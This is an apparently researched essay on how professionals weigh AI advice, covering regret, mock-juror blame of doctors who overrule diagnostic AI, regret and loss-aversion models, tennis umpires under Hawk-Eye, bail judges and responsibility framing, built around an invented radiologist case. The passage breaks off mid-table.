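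Existing research on doctors doesn't answer this question. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, covered studies of clinicians' performance, attitudes such as trust, and decisions, but did not examine regret. The studies measured performance much more often than attitudes or decisions. Thirteen studies in the published version separated correct from incorrect AI advice, so some of the materials for a study of regret already exist.

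Researchers could add a regret question to an experiment like Yi and colleagues'. After the last image, they could show clinicians the correct diagnoses and ask how much they regretted each error. This would test real professionals on their own decisions and include both kinds of error. However, Yi and colleagues' clinicians erred far less often by accepting the AI's diagnosis than by rejecting it, so a study would need many readings to collect enough cases of clinicians wrongly accepting it.

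That still wouldn't separate the effect of following the machine from the effect of the machine being wrong. When one of two options would have turned out well, a bad outcome always means the person either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Researchers would have to add cases that end badly despite a correct decision. For example, a radiologist could act on a correct flag and the patient could die in surgery, or she could dismiss a false flag and the patient could have a stroke the next day for an unrelated reason.

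If doctors felt worse in the first case than in the second, the reason might be that they had followed the machine, or only that a death in surgery seems worse than a stroke at home. The researchers would need to match the injuries and to tell some doctors that their colleagues usually follow the machine and others that their colleagues usually don't. They should also record each doctor's opinion before showing the machine's, to distinguish doctors who deferred to the machine from those who already agreed with it.

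## How do others judge a professional who overruled a machine that was right?

People tend to blame a doctor more for overruling a machine that was right than for following one that was wrong. In the regret experiments, however, people who imagined making these two errors regretted them about equally. Most of the evidence on blame comes from lay people who read a short invented malpractice case, and none comes from a real trial.

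### Defying a diagnostic aid

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a patient's case ended badly. The doctor agreed with a computerised decision aid, heeded it against his own opinion, defied it, or used no aid. Participants blamed the doctor less if he had agreed with the aid or heeded it. They blamed a doctor who defied the aid about as much as one who didn't use one.

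Participants blamed a doctor less for a mistake made by following the aid against his own opinion than for one made by overruling it. The doctor who followed the aid is like the radiologist who sees blood but accepts the software's all-clear. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted how harsh a layperson would be. In an earlier experiment with 59 undergraduates, using an aid softened people's ratings of a doctor who got the diagnosis wrong, but it also reduced the credit they gave to one who got it right.

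A doctor may be judged less harshly for never consulting the machine than for consulting it and overruling it. In the experiments reported in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021), participants gave high ratings to a doctor who consulted an aid and followed it, and low ratings to one who consulted it and ignored its advice. They did not mark a doctor down for leaving an available aid unused, even after learning that it was more accurate than the doctor. But they rated him lower if he distrusted the aid than if he thought he already knew what it would recommend, even though he gave up the same information either way.

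Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent jury-eligible American adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about a possible case of appendicitis. The versions differed in whether the doctor used a diagnostic aid, how many symptoms the patient had, and whether the decision about operating fitted those symptoms. Using the aid made no difference to whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. But jurors who found against a doctor wanted a harsher punishment if he had gone against the aid's advice than if he had followed it.

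*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), the team's earlier conference abstract, reported an effect on the verdict as well as on punishment. Jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who used the aid and ignored its recommendation for a patient with a high appendicitis score. The published version concludes that using an aid did not influence the verdict. The result about punishment is safer to rely on because it appears in both versions.

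### Following the machine and following normal practice

A doctor who rejects a machine's advice may also be departing from normal practice, and people could blame her for either. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, separated these two factors in a survey of about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. The AI was therefore wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice, and Tobia and colleagues interpret it as having been right whenever the doctor rejected it.

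Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table lists both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

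| Mean reasonableness, from 1 to 7 | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Rejected AI, standard dose | Rejected AI, unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US adults, 2020** | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| **US adults, 2023** | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| **German adults** | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| **German physicians** | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the unusual dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. People thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against it. Many of them presumably didn't know how dangerous that much of a chemotherapy drug might be.

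Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. That left between 284 and 401 people in each group, an imbalance that could have distorted the comparison, but the results held when they included everyone.

The American results replicated in 2023, but the penalty for rejecting the AI fell to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Two surveys aren't enough to show that the prediction was wrong, especially since participants in the second answered a differently worded question and had to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit.

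Of the participants in these experiments, the German physicians are the most similar to the radiologist's own colleagues. They rated the doctor more leniently overall than the lay people did, but their ratings were still about half a point lower on average when the doctor rejected the AI's advice. Their ratings were lowest when the doctor rejected a recommendation for the standard dose. There were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals, and they may know less about judging malpractice than the experts German courts appoint.

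As with regret, how much others blame the radiologist may depend on her department's habits. If the department usually acts on the software's flags, she went against normal practice as well as the software. *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Prentice and Koehler, 2003) reports two experiments in which hundreds of mock jurors assigned more blame and punishment to doctors and stockbrokers who had recommended something untraditional. It hardly mattered whether they had recommended acting or doing nothing, so the radiologist probably can't expect much leniency for merely leaving the man untreated.

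### When the AI flagged what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested a case much like the invented one in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that they recruited members of the public. Of the 1,334 participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

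Each participant read one of five versions. The radiologist had no AI, or used one that missed the abnormality too, or used one that found it. Two further versions added an error rate. Some participants learned that the AI which missed the abnormality had a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it passes as clean are not. Others learned that the AI which found it had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of its flags are false. The percentages below come from the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

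| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **AI missed it too, 1% of its all-clears are wrong** | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| **AI found it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| **AI found it, half of its flags are false** | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of people who found against the radiologist was nearly 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when there was no AI (p = .01). When the AI missed the bleed too, the share was about 6 points lower than with no AI, which could easily be chance. Pezzo and Pezzo, by contrast, had found that people blamed a doctor less for following the aid, and no more for defying it, than they blamed a doctor without one. Both studies found more blame for defying a machine than for following it, but they disagree about whether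 people judge a doctor with no machine more like one who defied it or one who followed it.

In the brain-bleed case, telling people that half of the AI's flags were false removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. In the cancer case, the same information reduced the share siding with the patient by less than 6 percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each group, a difference that small isn't good evidence of any effect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to how severe they thought each outcome was; the cancer patient died after a delay in treatment.

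Bernstein attributes the penalty to people's tendency to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", so a reminder that it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. The reminder also helped when the AI had missed the bleed, and Bernstein and colleagues think that hearing about one imperfect reader may make people more forgiving of another. A simpler explanation for that result is that people may have thought the bleed was hard to see if it was missed by a program that is right about 99% of the scans it passes. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that 10% of the all-clears are wrong, instead of 1%. The higher rate should help the radiologist at least as much if people only need reminding that AI makes mistakes, but less if they take the program's miss as evidence that the bleed was faint.

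### Reading the scan twice

Much the same team then asked whether it matters how the radiologist uses the AI. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 participants who read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The doctors needed to know whether the patient's brain was bleeding before giving t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen such bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

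In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes.

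Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not examine the reasons for this difference. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. A third version, in which the radiologist looks twice with the flag already on the screen, would help separate these explanations.

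A second look does not necessarily make it reasonable to dismiss the flag. To bring the man's chance of a bleed from 17% to below the 9% threshold, she would have to catch more than half of the bleeds missed the first time, just as a second radiologist would. That is hard when she has just decided that the bright line is an artefact, so a second reading may be more likely to persuade a jury than to protect the next patient.

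### Does a correct flag show negligence?

Doctors are negligent if their care falls below the standard expected of them, and a bad result doesn't prove that it did. Participants in the double-reading study first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, but some may still have judged by the outcome. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes research in which mock jurors considered the severity of an injury when deciding whether someone was liable, though in theory severity should affect only damages.

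Outcome bias may therefore explain why some of the 56.3% found against a radiologist who had no AI. It can't explain why the figure rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed, because the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. Jurors in the filmed trial also took the quality of the decision into account. The patient suffered the same harm in all eight versions, but jurors were more likely to side with a doctor who had operated when there were many symptoms, or held off when there were few, than with one who had done the opposite.

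The extra blame could be partly fair. If a program found the bleed, that is some evidence that a competent radiologist could have found it, though the evidence is weaker if the program often flags clean scans.

Suppose a juror thinks, before learning that the program flagged the bleed, that it was equally likely to be plain or so faint that the scan looked clean. The program flags 95% of plain bleeds but can't distinguish faint ones from clean scans, so it flags 10% of each. After learning of the flag, the juror should put the chance that the bleed was plain at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the program flagged half of all clean scans, and so half of faint bleeds, the chance would be about 66%.

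Even if the program raises few false alarms, a correct flag can be weak evidence that the radiologist missed something visible. The evidence gets weaker as the program gets better at finding bleeds too faint for a person to see. If it can find 80% of those, its flag raises the chance that this bleed was plain to see only from 50% to 54%.

A radiologist who couldn't have seen the bleed might still be negligent for ignoring the flag. The share of flags that are false matters more here. Bernstein and colleagues used a figure of 50%, the same as for the software in the invented case. After a negative reading, a flag from that software raised the chance of a bleed from 2.3% to 17%, so the man's radiologist was more at fault for sending him home than she would have been without the software. Yet in the brain-bleed case, people who learned that half the flags were false blamed the radiologist no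 more than did people who read about a radiologist with no AI.

They may have been too lenient. Someone who hears that half of a program's flags are false could easily conclude that it does no better than a coin toss, even though a flag from the invented software raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to 50%. But if the patient in the experiment was having a stroke without a bleed, acting on a false flag could have deprived him of a useful drug as well as keeping him on the ward for a night. A doctor could reasonably want stronger evidence before withholding the drug, so 17% might not have been enough.

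The AI was right in both versions of the brain-bleed case in which it flagged the bleed, but the extra blame disappeared when people learned how often its flags were false. This suggests that they weren't simply punishing the radiologist for rejecting a correct answer. People who treat a flag as evidence should respond in roughly this way. In the cancer case, most of the extra blame remained, so people may not treat flags as evidence consistently.

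Both error rates are also easy to misread without knowing how common bleeds are. If only 1% of scans show a bleed, a program that flags scans at random will be wrong about 1% of the scans it passes, which is the same false omission rate that helped the radiologist. At that same 1%, a program that catches 90% of bleeds but whose flags are false half the time must flag fewer than 1 in 100 clean scans, and dismissing one of its flags would be hard to defend. To use error rates fairly, a court would need to know how many bleeds the program catches, how many clean scans it flags, and how common bleeds are among patients like this one.

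### From mock jurors to courts

The filmed trial gives some reason to doubt that a correct flag would affect real verdicts as much as these experiments suggest. Jurors who watched witnesses and lawyers punished a doctor more harshly if he had defied the aid, but in the published analysis the use of an aid did not change whether they found against him. People who read only a few paragraphs have much less information, so one striking fact about an AI may influence them more. But the filmed trial used a simple score for appendicitis, and jurors might react differently to software that had marked the exact spot.

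Mock jurors who read short cases may also be harsher than real ones. Of the 655 people who gave usable answers about the filmed trial, 249 (38%) found against the doctor, compared with 56.3% in the brain-bleed case without AI. Vidmar (2008), in *Juries and Medical Malpractice Claims*, reports that doctors win about three in four of the malpractice cases that go to trial, and that juries' verdicts on negligence roughly match the assessments of medical experts. These differences make it unwise to read 72.9% as the radiologist's chance of losing in court. They don't measure how misleading the short cases are, though, because the figures come from very different cases and lawyers probably settle many of those with the weakest defences before trial.

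In an American trial, each side would also call experts. The man's lawyer might show jurors the flagged line, and the radiologist's might explain how many flags are false. Tobia and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether jurors would tend to believe the expert who favours taking the AI's advice. In Germany, a court-appointed expert usually has far more influence than one hired by either side, so Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed physicians.

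Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but the experiments could still matter because both sides bargain over what they think a jury would do. There are not yet enough real cases about medical AI to check those guesses against, though there may be soon. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives figures from Leonard Berlin for Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after doctors began using it, and the first over MRI came after only four.

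The radiologist's colleagues, who review her scans, and her managers are the people most likely to judge her, but none of these experiments tested them as judges. They know her record, can open the scan, and may also have dismissed flags from the same software that week.

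## How does the prospect of regret change the decision?

Anticipated regret is regret that a person expects to feel and takes into account when deciding. The radiologist may keep the man in partly because she can imagine how she would feel if he came back with a bleed. If she expects to feel worse after dismissing a flag than after missing a bleed unaided, the flag affects her decision both as evidence of a bleed and by increasing the regret she expects to feel if she misses one.

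In the studies described here, researchers did not ask people how much regret they expected. They had to infer what people were trying to avoid from the decisions of tennis umpires, bail judges, and doctors answering exam-style questions.

### Regret theory

In standard economic theory, how good a choice is depends only on what it leads to. In 1982, David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people also care about what they would have got from the option they gave up. In regret theory, the value of choosing A when B was available is

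value of A's outcome + R(value of A's outcome − value of B's outcome)

R stands for regret or its opposite, rejoicing. It is negative if B would have turned out better, positive if A turned out better, and zero if they were equally good. The decision-maker works out this total for each way things could go, weights it by how likely that is, and picks the option with the higher average.

In the man's scores from earlier, dismissing a flag on a real bleed loses 50 points and acting on a false flag loses 3. If the radiologist's regret is the square of the lost points, divided by 50, and we ignore rejoicing, she feels 50 points of regret over a missed bleed and 0.18 over an unnecessary night on the ward. With regret added, she weighs 100 points against 3.18 instead of 50 against 3, so her action threshold falls from about 6% to about 3%.

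The threshold moves only because regret grows faster than the loss. If each lost point brought one point of regret, both errors would count double and the threshold would stay at 6%.

Bell, Loomes and Sugden used regret to explain choices that are hard to reconcile with the standard theory, such as one person buying both insurance and lottery tickets. They didn't think it was irrational to take regret into account. That seems right for someone buying a lottery ticket, who bears both the loss and the regret. It is harder to defend for the radiologist, whose regret would be over harm to the man with the bleed. Her distress matters, but few people would want her to put him at much greater risk to avoid it.

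The formula also does not include advice, so the radiologist's regret over a missed bleed comes out the same whether the software flagged the bleed, cleared the scan or was switched off. Regret theory can therefore explain why she might be more cautious than the probabilities warrant, but not why she might defer more to the software.

### Recommendations as reference points

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who has some private evidence, sees a machine's recommendation, and chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as keeping the man in hospital or sending him home. Either choice can be a mistake that causes a loss. If the mistake went against the recommendation, the decision-maker suffers an additional loss that the patient does not.

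Suppose again that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that the radiologist counts an error double if she made it by overruling the software. Give an ordinary false alarm a weight of 1. When the software flags a scan, dismissing a real bleed now has a weight of 20, and acting on a false flag still has a weight of 1. When the software clears a scan, keeping a healthy man in hospital has a weight of 2 because she has overruled the software, while missing a bleed still has a weight of 10.

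| Action threshold | All errors count normally | Errors against the software count double |
|---|---|---|
| **Software flags the scan** | 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9% | 1 ÷ (1 + 20) = 5% |
| **Software passes the scan** | 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9% | 2 ÷ (2 + 10) = 17% |

She now defers to the machine too much in both directions. After a flag, she keeps in men with a 5% to 9% chance of a bleed, who should go home. After an all-clear, she sends home men with a 9% to 17% chance, who should stay.

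The man whose scan the software cleared, although she saw blood, belongs to the second group. His chance of a bleed was 16.5% before rounding, just below the doubled threshold of 16.7%. She could therefore have read the evidence correctly and still sent him home, because it seemed worse to be wrong after overruling the software than after agreeing with it.

Over 1,000 scans at the original rates, the doubling would make her miss 8 more bleeds and raise about 40 fewer false alarms. Total harm to patients would rise from 151 to 190, the same as if the software decided every case, because she would act on every flag and on nothing else. She would still read each scan, but her reading would no longer affect any patient. The doubling is only just large enough to do this. If she counted errors made by overruling the software 1.9 times instead of twice, she would still act when she saw blood that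 the software had not flagged.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people defer more as the extra penalty for wrongly overruling a recommendation grows, until they go against it only when they are sure of the right answer. A recommendation can then be worse than none. Suppose the radiologist uses the program that flags half of all scans at random, and an error she makes by going against it counts five times as much to her. Her threshold after a flag would be just under 2%, and even a scan she reads as clean has a 2.3% chance of a bleed, so she would keep in everyone the program flagged. The total penalty would be about 570, compared with 245 without the program.

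Part of the extra penalty might come from the institution, because a bad result may attract an audit or a lawsuit more readily if the doctor went against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be lopsided, because a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. If so, the radiologist's threshold might fall a long way after a flag but barely move after an all-clear.

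The other source is psychological. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Suppose the reference point is what would have happened if the radiologist had followed the software. A wrong override is then a loss, and a right one is a gain. If she minds losses twice as much as she values gains, her thresholds are those in the table.

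This comes close to anticipated regret, although McLaughlin and Spiess describe it as loss aversion. In regret theory, people compare their choice with whatever option they gave up, whereas here they compare it only with the machine's option, so someone who follows a wrong all-clear feels no extra loss.

The experiments on regret give little support to the assumption that wrongly overruling a machine is worse for the professional than wrongly following one. People who imagined following a wrong algorithm regretted it about as much as those who imagined rejecting a right one. The evidence on blame fits the assumption better, because mock jurors tend to be harsher on a doctor who defied a correct machine. If professionals do have an extra reason to avoid wrongly overruling a machine, it may be the prospect of other people's blame more than the prospect of regret.

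### Umpires and Hawk-Eye

In 2006, professional tennis players began to challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. The cameras had already been recording at some tournaments, so researchers could check umpires' original calls from before and after the change. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, but also called more balls in. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reports that mistakes fell by 8% overall but rose by 22.9% on close serves.

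The rules of tennis may explain why umpires moved towards calling balls "in". When Hawk-Eye overturns a wrong "in" call, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and both players have reason to argue.

In a February 2025 revision of their paper, Almog and colleagues estimated that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. As a rough illustration, an umpire who had previously minded wrong "out" and wrong "in" calls equally would have called a ball out whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be out. With the extra 37%, the same umpire would need to be about 58% sure (1.37 ÷ 2.37).

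Almog, Gauriot and colleagues are more cautious in the latest version of the study, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026). They leave the 37% out of the main text and find that the fall in overall mistakes, 1.1 percentage points for balls within 100 mm of the line, could be due to chance once they allow for differences between matches.

The change in the kind of mistake is clearer. Before review was introduced, umpires called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and this rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterward. Wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points, a drop that on its own could be due to chance. The change just outside the line differed from the average change up to 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (p = .034). In the tournaments with data from both periods, the difference was 10.2 points and no longer significant.

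Even if the shift is real, it is only indirect evidence of a psychological cost, because nobody asked the umpires how they felt. The 37% is the extra weight on one error that would account for their calls in a model of umpires with limited attention, so anything else that pushed them towards "in" could be miscounted as a psychological cost. Before review, they called "in" on only about 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line, and some may have learned from the replays that they were calling too many out. Supervisors could also have pressed them to call more balls in, though a leading official said that nobody had instructed umpires to do so.

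Umpires also changed their calls during matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls in. The increase was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. Embarrassment might explain this, but so might learning from the correction, and Almog and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two.

Unlike the radiologist, the umpires made their calls before seeing the machine's answer. Her situation would be closer to theirs if software checked her reports after she filed them. The tennis results suggest that she might then lean towards whichever error would be less awkward if exposed, which may be the more harmful one.

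### Judges who already had the risk score

A recommendation usually arrives with new information, which makes it hard to measure their separate effects. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which the recommendation came without new information. Judges in Kentucky already had a prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must post to get out of jail, if the risk was low or moderate.

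According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?*, scores of 6 to 13 counted as moderate and scores of 14 to 24 as high. Judges therefore received a recommendation of leniency for a defendant who scored 13 but not for one who scored 14. Albright compared how judges treated such defendants before and after the policy.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise could be due to the scores themselves, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low risk without a score.

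Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability, so errors made while following it hurt less. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. McLaughlin and Spiess make the slightly different assumption that an error hurts more when the decision-maker has overruled the machine.

It can be impossible to tell from decisions alone whether people are afraid to overrule a machine or feel safer following it. When the software passes a scan, the radiologist's threshold for overruling it rises to 1 in 6 whether she counts a false alarm as twice as bad or a miss as half as bad. So Albright's results don't show whether the judges were afraid to go against the recommendation or felt safer following it. The judges may also not have been thinking about blame, and simply taken the policy as a sign of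 what the state wanted.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates. Albright counted decisions about money bail, not people in jail, so both findings could be right. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools, so many judges can resist whatever pressure a recommendation creates.

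### Dividing responsibility between doctors and AI

If people defer partly to avoid responsibility, changing who is responsible should change what they decide. Liu and Wu tested this with licensed physicians in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from a medical licensing exam, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons. Those who disagreed could change their answer.

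The physicians were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another read that the physician was fully responsible for the result, and a third read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth group, called "dynamic," saw a reminder about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The last column shows the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 is ideal.

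| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| **No special instructions** | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| **Physician fully responsible** | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| **Shared equally** | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| **Reminder at disagreement** | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect, perhaps because those given no special instructions already assumed they were. Physicians who shared responsibility equally were much worse at judging how likely they were to be right. Their accuracy was almost 10 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .07). The reminder improved both accuracy and confidence.

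The physicians who shared responsibility and those who got the reminder agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. All four groups started with similar accuracy. The reminder therefore seems to have helped physicians judge better when to change their minds. Counting how often physicians follow the AI would not show this improvement in their decisions.

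Liu and Wu think that physicians who shared responsibility may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminder might also have worked just by making physicians stop and look again. A fifth group, given a reminder that didn't mention responsibility, would help settle this. Each group had only 24 physicians. None of them could harm a patient or face a lawsuit, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to statements about responsibility more than how they respond to real responsibility.

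### When does the pressure help?

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra penalty for going against the machine can never improve decisions. But the model assumes that people otherwise weigh the evidence correctly, and many don't.

Suppose the radiologist underrated the software's flag and put the man's chance of a bleed at 7% when it was really 17%. With the ordinary 9% threshold, she would send him home. If she counted a mistake made by overruling the software as twice as bad, her threshold would be 5% and she would keep him in, so her fear of wrongly overruling the software would make up for underrating its flag.

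The same pressure can therefore improve one doctor's decisions and worsen another's. If a radiologist ignores the software altogether, her patients suffer 245 units of harm per 1,000 scans, and pressure strong enough to make her always follow it would reduce that to 190. For a colleague who weighs the software's flags and her own readings properly, the same pressure would raise the harm from 151 to 190.

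Since real overrides have a poor record, more deference would probably help many professionals. But pressure to defer also falls on people who override well, like the one judge in ten who beat the algorithm in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, and the overrides it prevents may not be the bad ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looked at judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual behavior. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. Either most of the extra people they detained would have behaved well, or there were too few to affect the overall rate.

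Pressure also means that an override needs stronger evidence to be justified. In the scanner-fault case, the radiologist needed to be at least 55% sure of the fault before dismissing the flag. If errors made by overriding the software count double, she has to be about 84% sure. If she is certain of the fault, the chance of a bleed is 2.3% and she would still override. But she would not override even then if those errors counted more than about 4.3 times as much as other errors.

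Fear of contradicting the software also leads to worse mistakes after an all-clear than after a flag. After a flag, it leads the radiologist to keep too many people in. If a man has a 7% chance of a bleed, keeping him in has an expected harm of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for sending him home. After an all-clear, it leads her to send too many people home. If a man has a 13% chance of a bleed, sending him home has an expected harm of 1.30, compared with 0.87 for keeping him in. The second mistake adds nearly twice as much expected harm as the first (0.43 compared with 0.23). A hospital should therefore worry more about doctors who are afraid to contradict an all-clear, even though lawsuits over unnecessary nights on the ward are presumably rare.

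In some departments, the pressure may instead be to override the software. Almog and colleagues mention experiments in which people disregarded AI recommendations because of how they would look to others, even though no money was at stake. A radiologist whose colleagues admire independent readers may override the software to avoid seeming to need it. She could also avoid the problem by never opening its result. Koon expects that tools whose output is hard to justify may be used little in high-risk settings.

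McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing what the machine recommends. If people are too reluctant to go against a certain recommendation, the designer should have the machine give it less often. Better still, the machine could return "don't know" in doubtful cases, as one system for predicting sepsis does. A doctor can't go against a recommendation she never received, so she is free to use her own judgement where it is most likely to add something. Even withholding a risk score can improve decisions if the pressure it puts on her would do more harm than the information would do good. For a doctor who isn't afraid to go against the software, though, withholding the score would only discard information.

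## What can a practitioner learn from a regretted case?

The next time the software flags a scan that looks clean to the radiologist, she will probably remember the man with the headache. The memory may help her if she made a particular mistake in his case, such as looking too quickly. But she can learn little from one missed bleed about how often she is wrong to dismiss flags.

No study described here followed professionals after they regretted overruling a machine. Researchers have instead studied gambles, sales bids, forecasts and imaginary patients.

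### The case for regret

In 2008, Epstude and Roese argued that thoughts about what might have been, which psychologists call counterfactual thoughts, help people do better next time. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* explains that their theory allows for this in two ways. A thought can point to a specific change, so a radiologist who thinks "if only I had compared this scan with the previous patient's" may do that next time. The thought can also motivate her to consider alternatives in general.

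*A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes an experiment in which participants read about a mishap, such as spilt milk. Some then read a thought like "I could have been more careful", while others judged how often such things happened to them. Everyone was then asked to say yes or no to being more careful in future, and those who had read the counterfactual thought answered faster. The thought may have brought the intention to mind, but people who quickly agree to be more careful don't always become more careful.

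Other experiments measured what people did. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe one by Creyer and Ross, in which participants played a salesperson and lost a large order. Their regret over the losing bid affected their next bid but not their answers to four other risky decision problems. In an experiment by Camille and colleagues, people chose between gambles and sometimes learned what the rejected gamble would have paid. Healthy participants felt regret and took it into account when choosing. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, appeared to do neither. Coricelli and colleagues later confirmed with brain scans that this region plays a role in regret.

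Regret can change choices without improving them. Someone who knows the odds of a gamble and avoids it only because they lost last time has learned nothing from the loss. *Praise for regret* (Saffrey, Summerville and Roese, 2008) found that people mostly view their regrets favourably, but this may be partly because they like to believe that something painful taught them a lesson.

What the radiologist learns depends on which alternative she imagines. If she wishes she had looked for longer, she may take a second look next time, and if she wishes she had acted on the flag, she may follow the software more often. In the original case she should have acted on the flag, and a longer look might not have changed her mind. If she knew about the scanner fault, she decided well, and either regret could lead her to change a sound habit.

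Regret can also stop people from learning. Zeelenberg and Pieters report that people choosing between a safe and a risky gamble tended to pick the one whose result they would learn whatever they chose, so they never found out if the other had paid more. A radiologist can similarly avoid regret by not looking up what happened to the patients she sent home.

### How little one miss proves

Suppose the radiologist doesn't know whether 5% or 20% of the flags she dismisses mark a real bleed. The action threshold is about 9%, so she is right to dismiss these flags if the rate is 5%, but should act on them if it is 20%.

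A miss is four times as likely at the 20% rate as at the 5% rate, so one miss multiplies the odds of the worse rate by four. If she thought the two rates equally likely before, she should now put the chance of the worse one at 80%. But each dismissal that ends well lowers those odds, because it is only 0.84 times as likely at the worse rate as at the better one (0.80 ÷ 0.95). Eight of them bring the odds back to about even, and a ninth makes the better rate slightly more likely.

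| What she counts | Odds of the 20% rate against the 5% rate |
|---|---|
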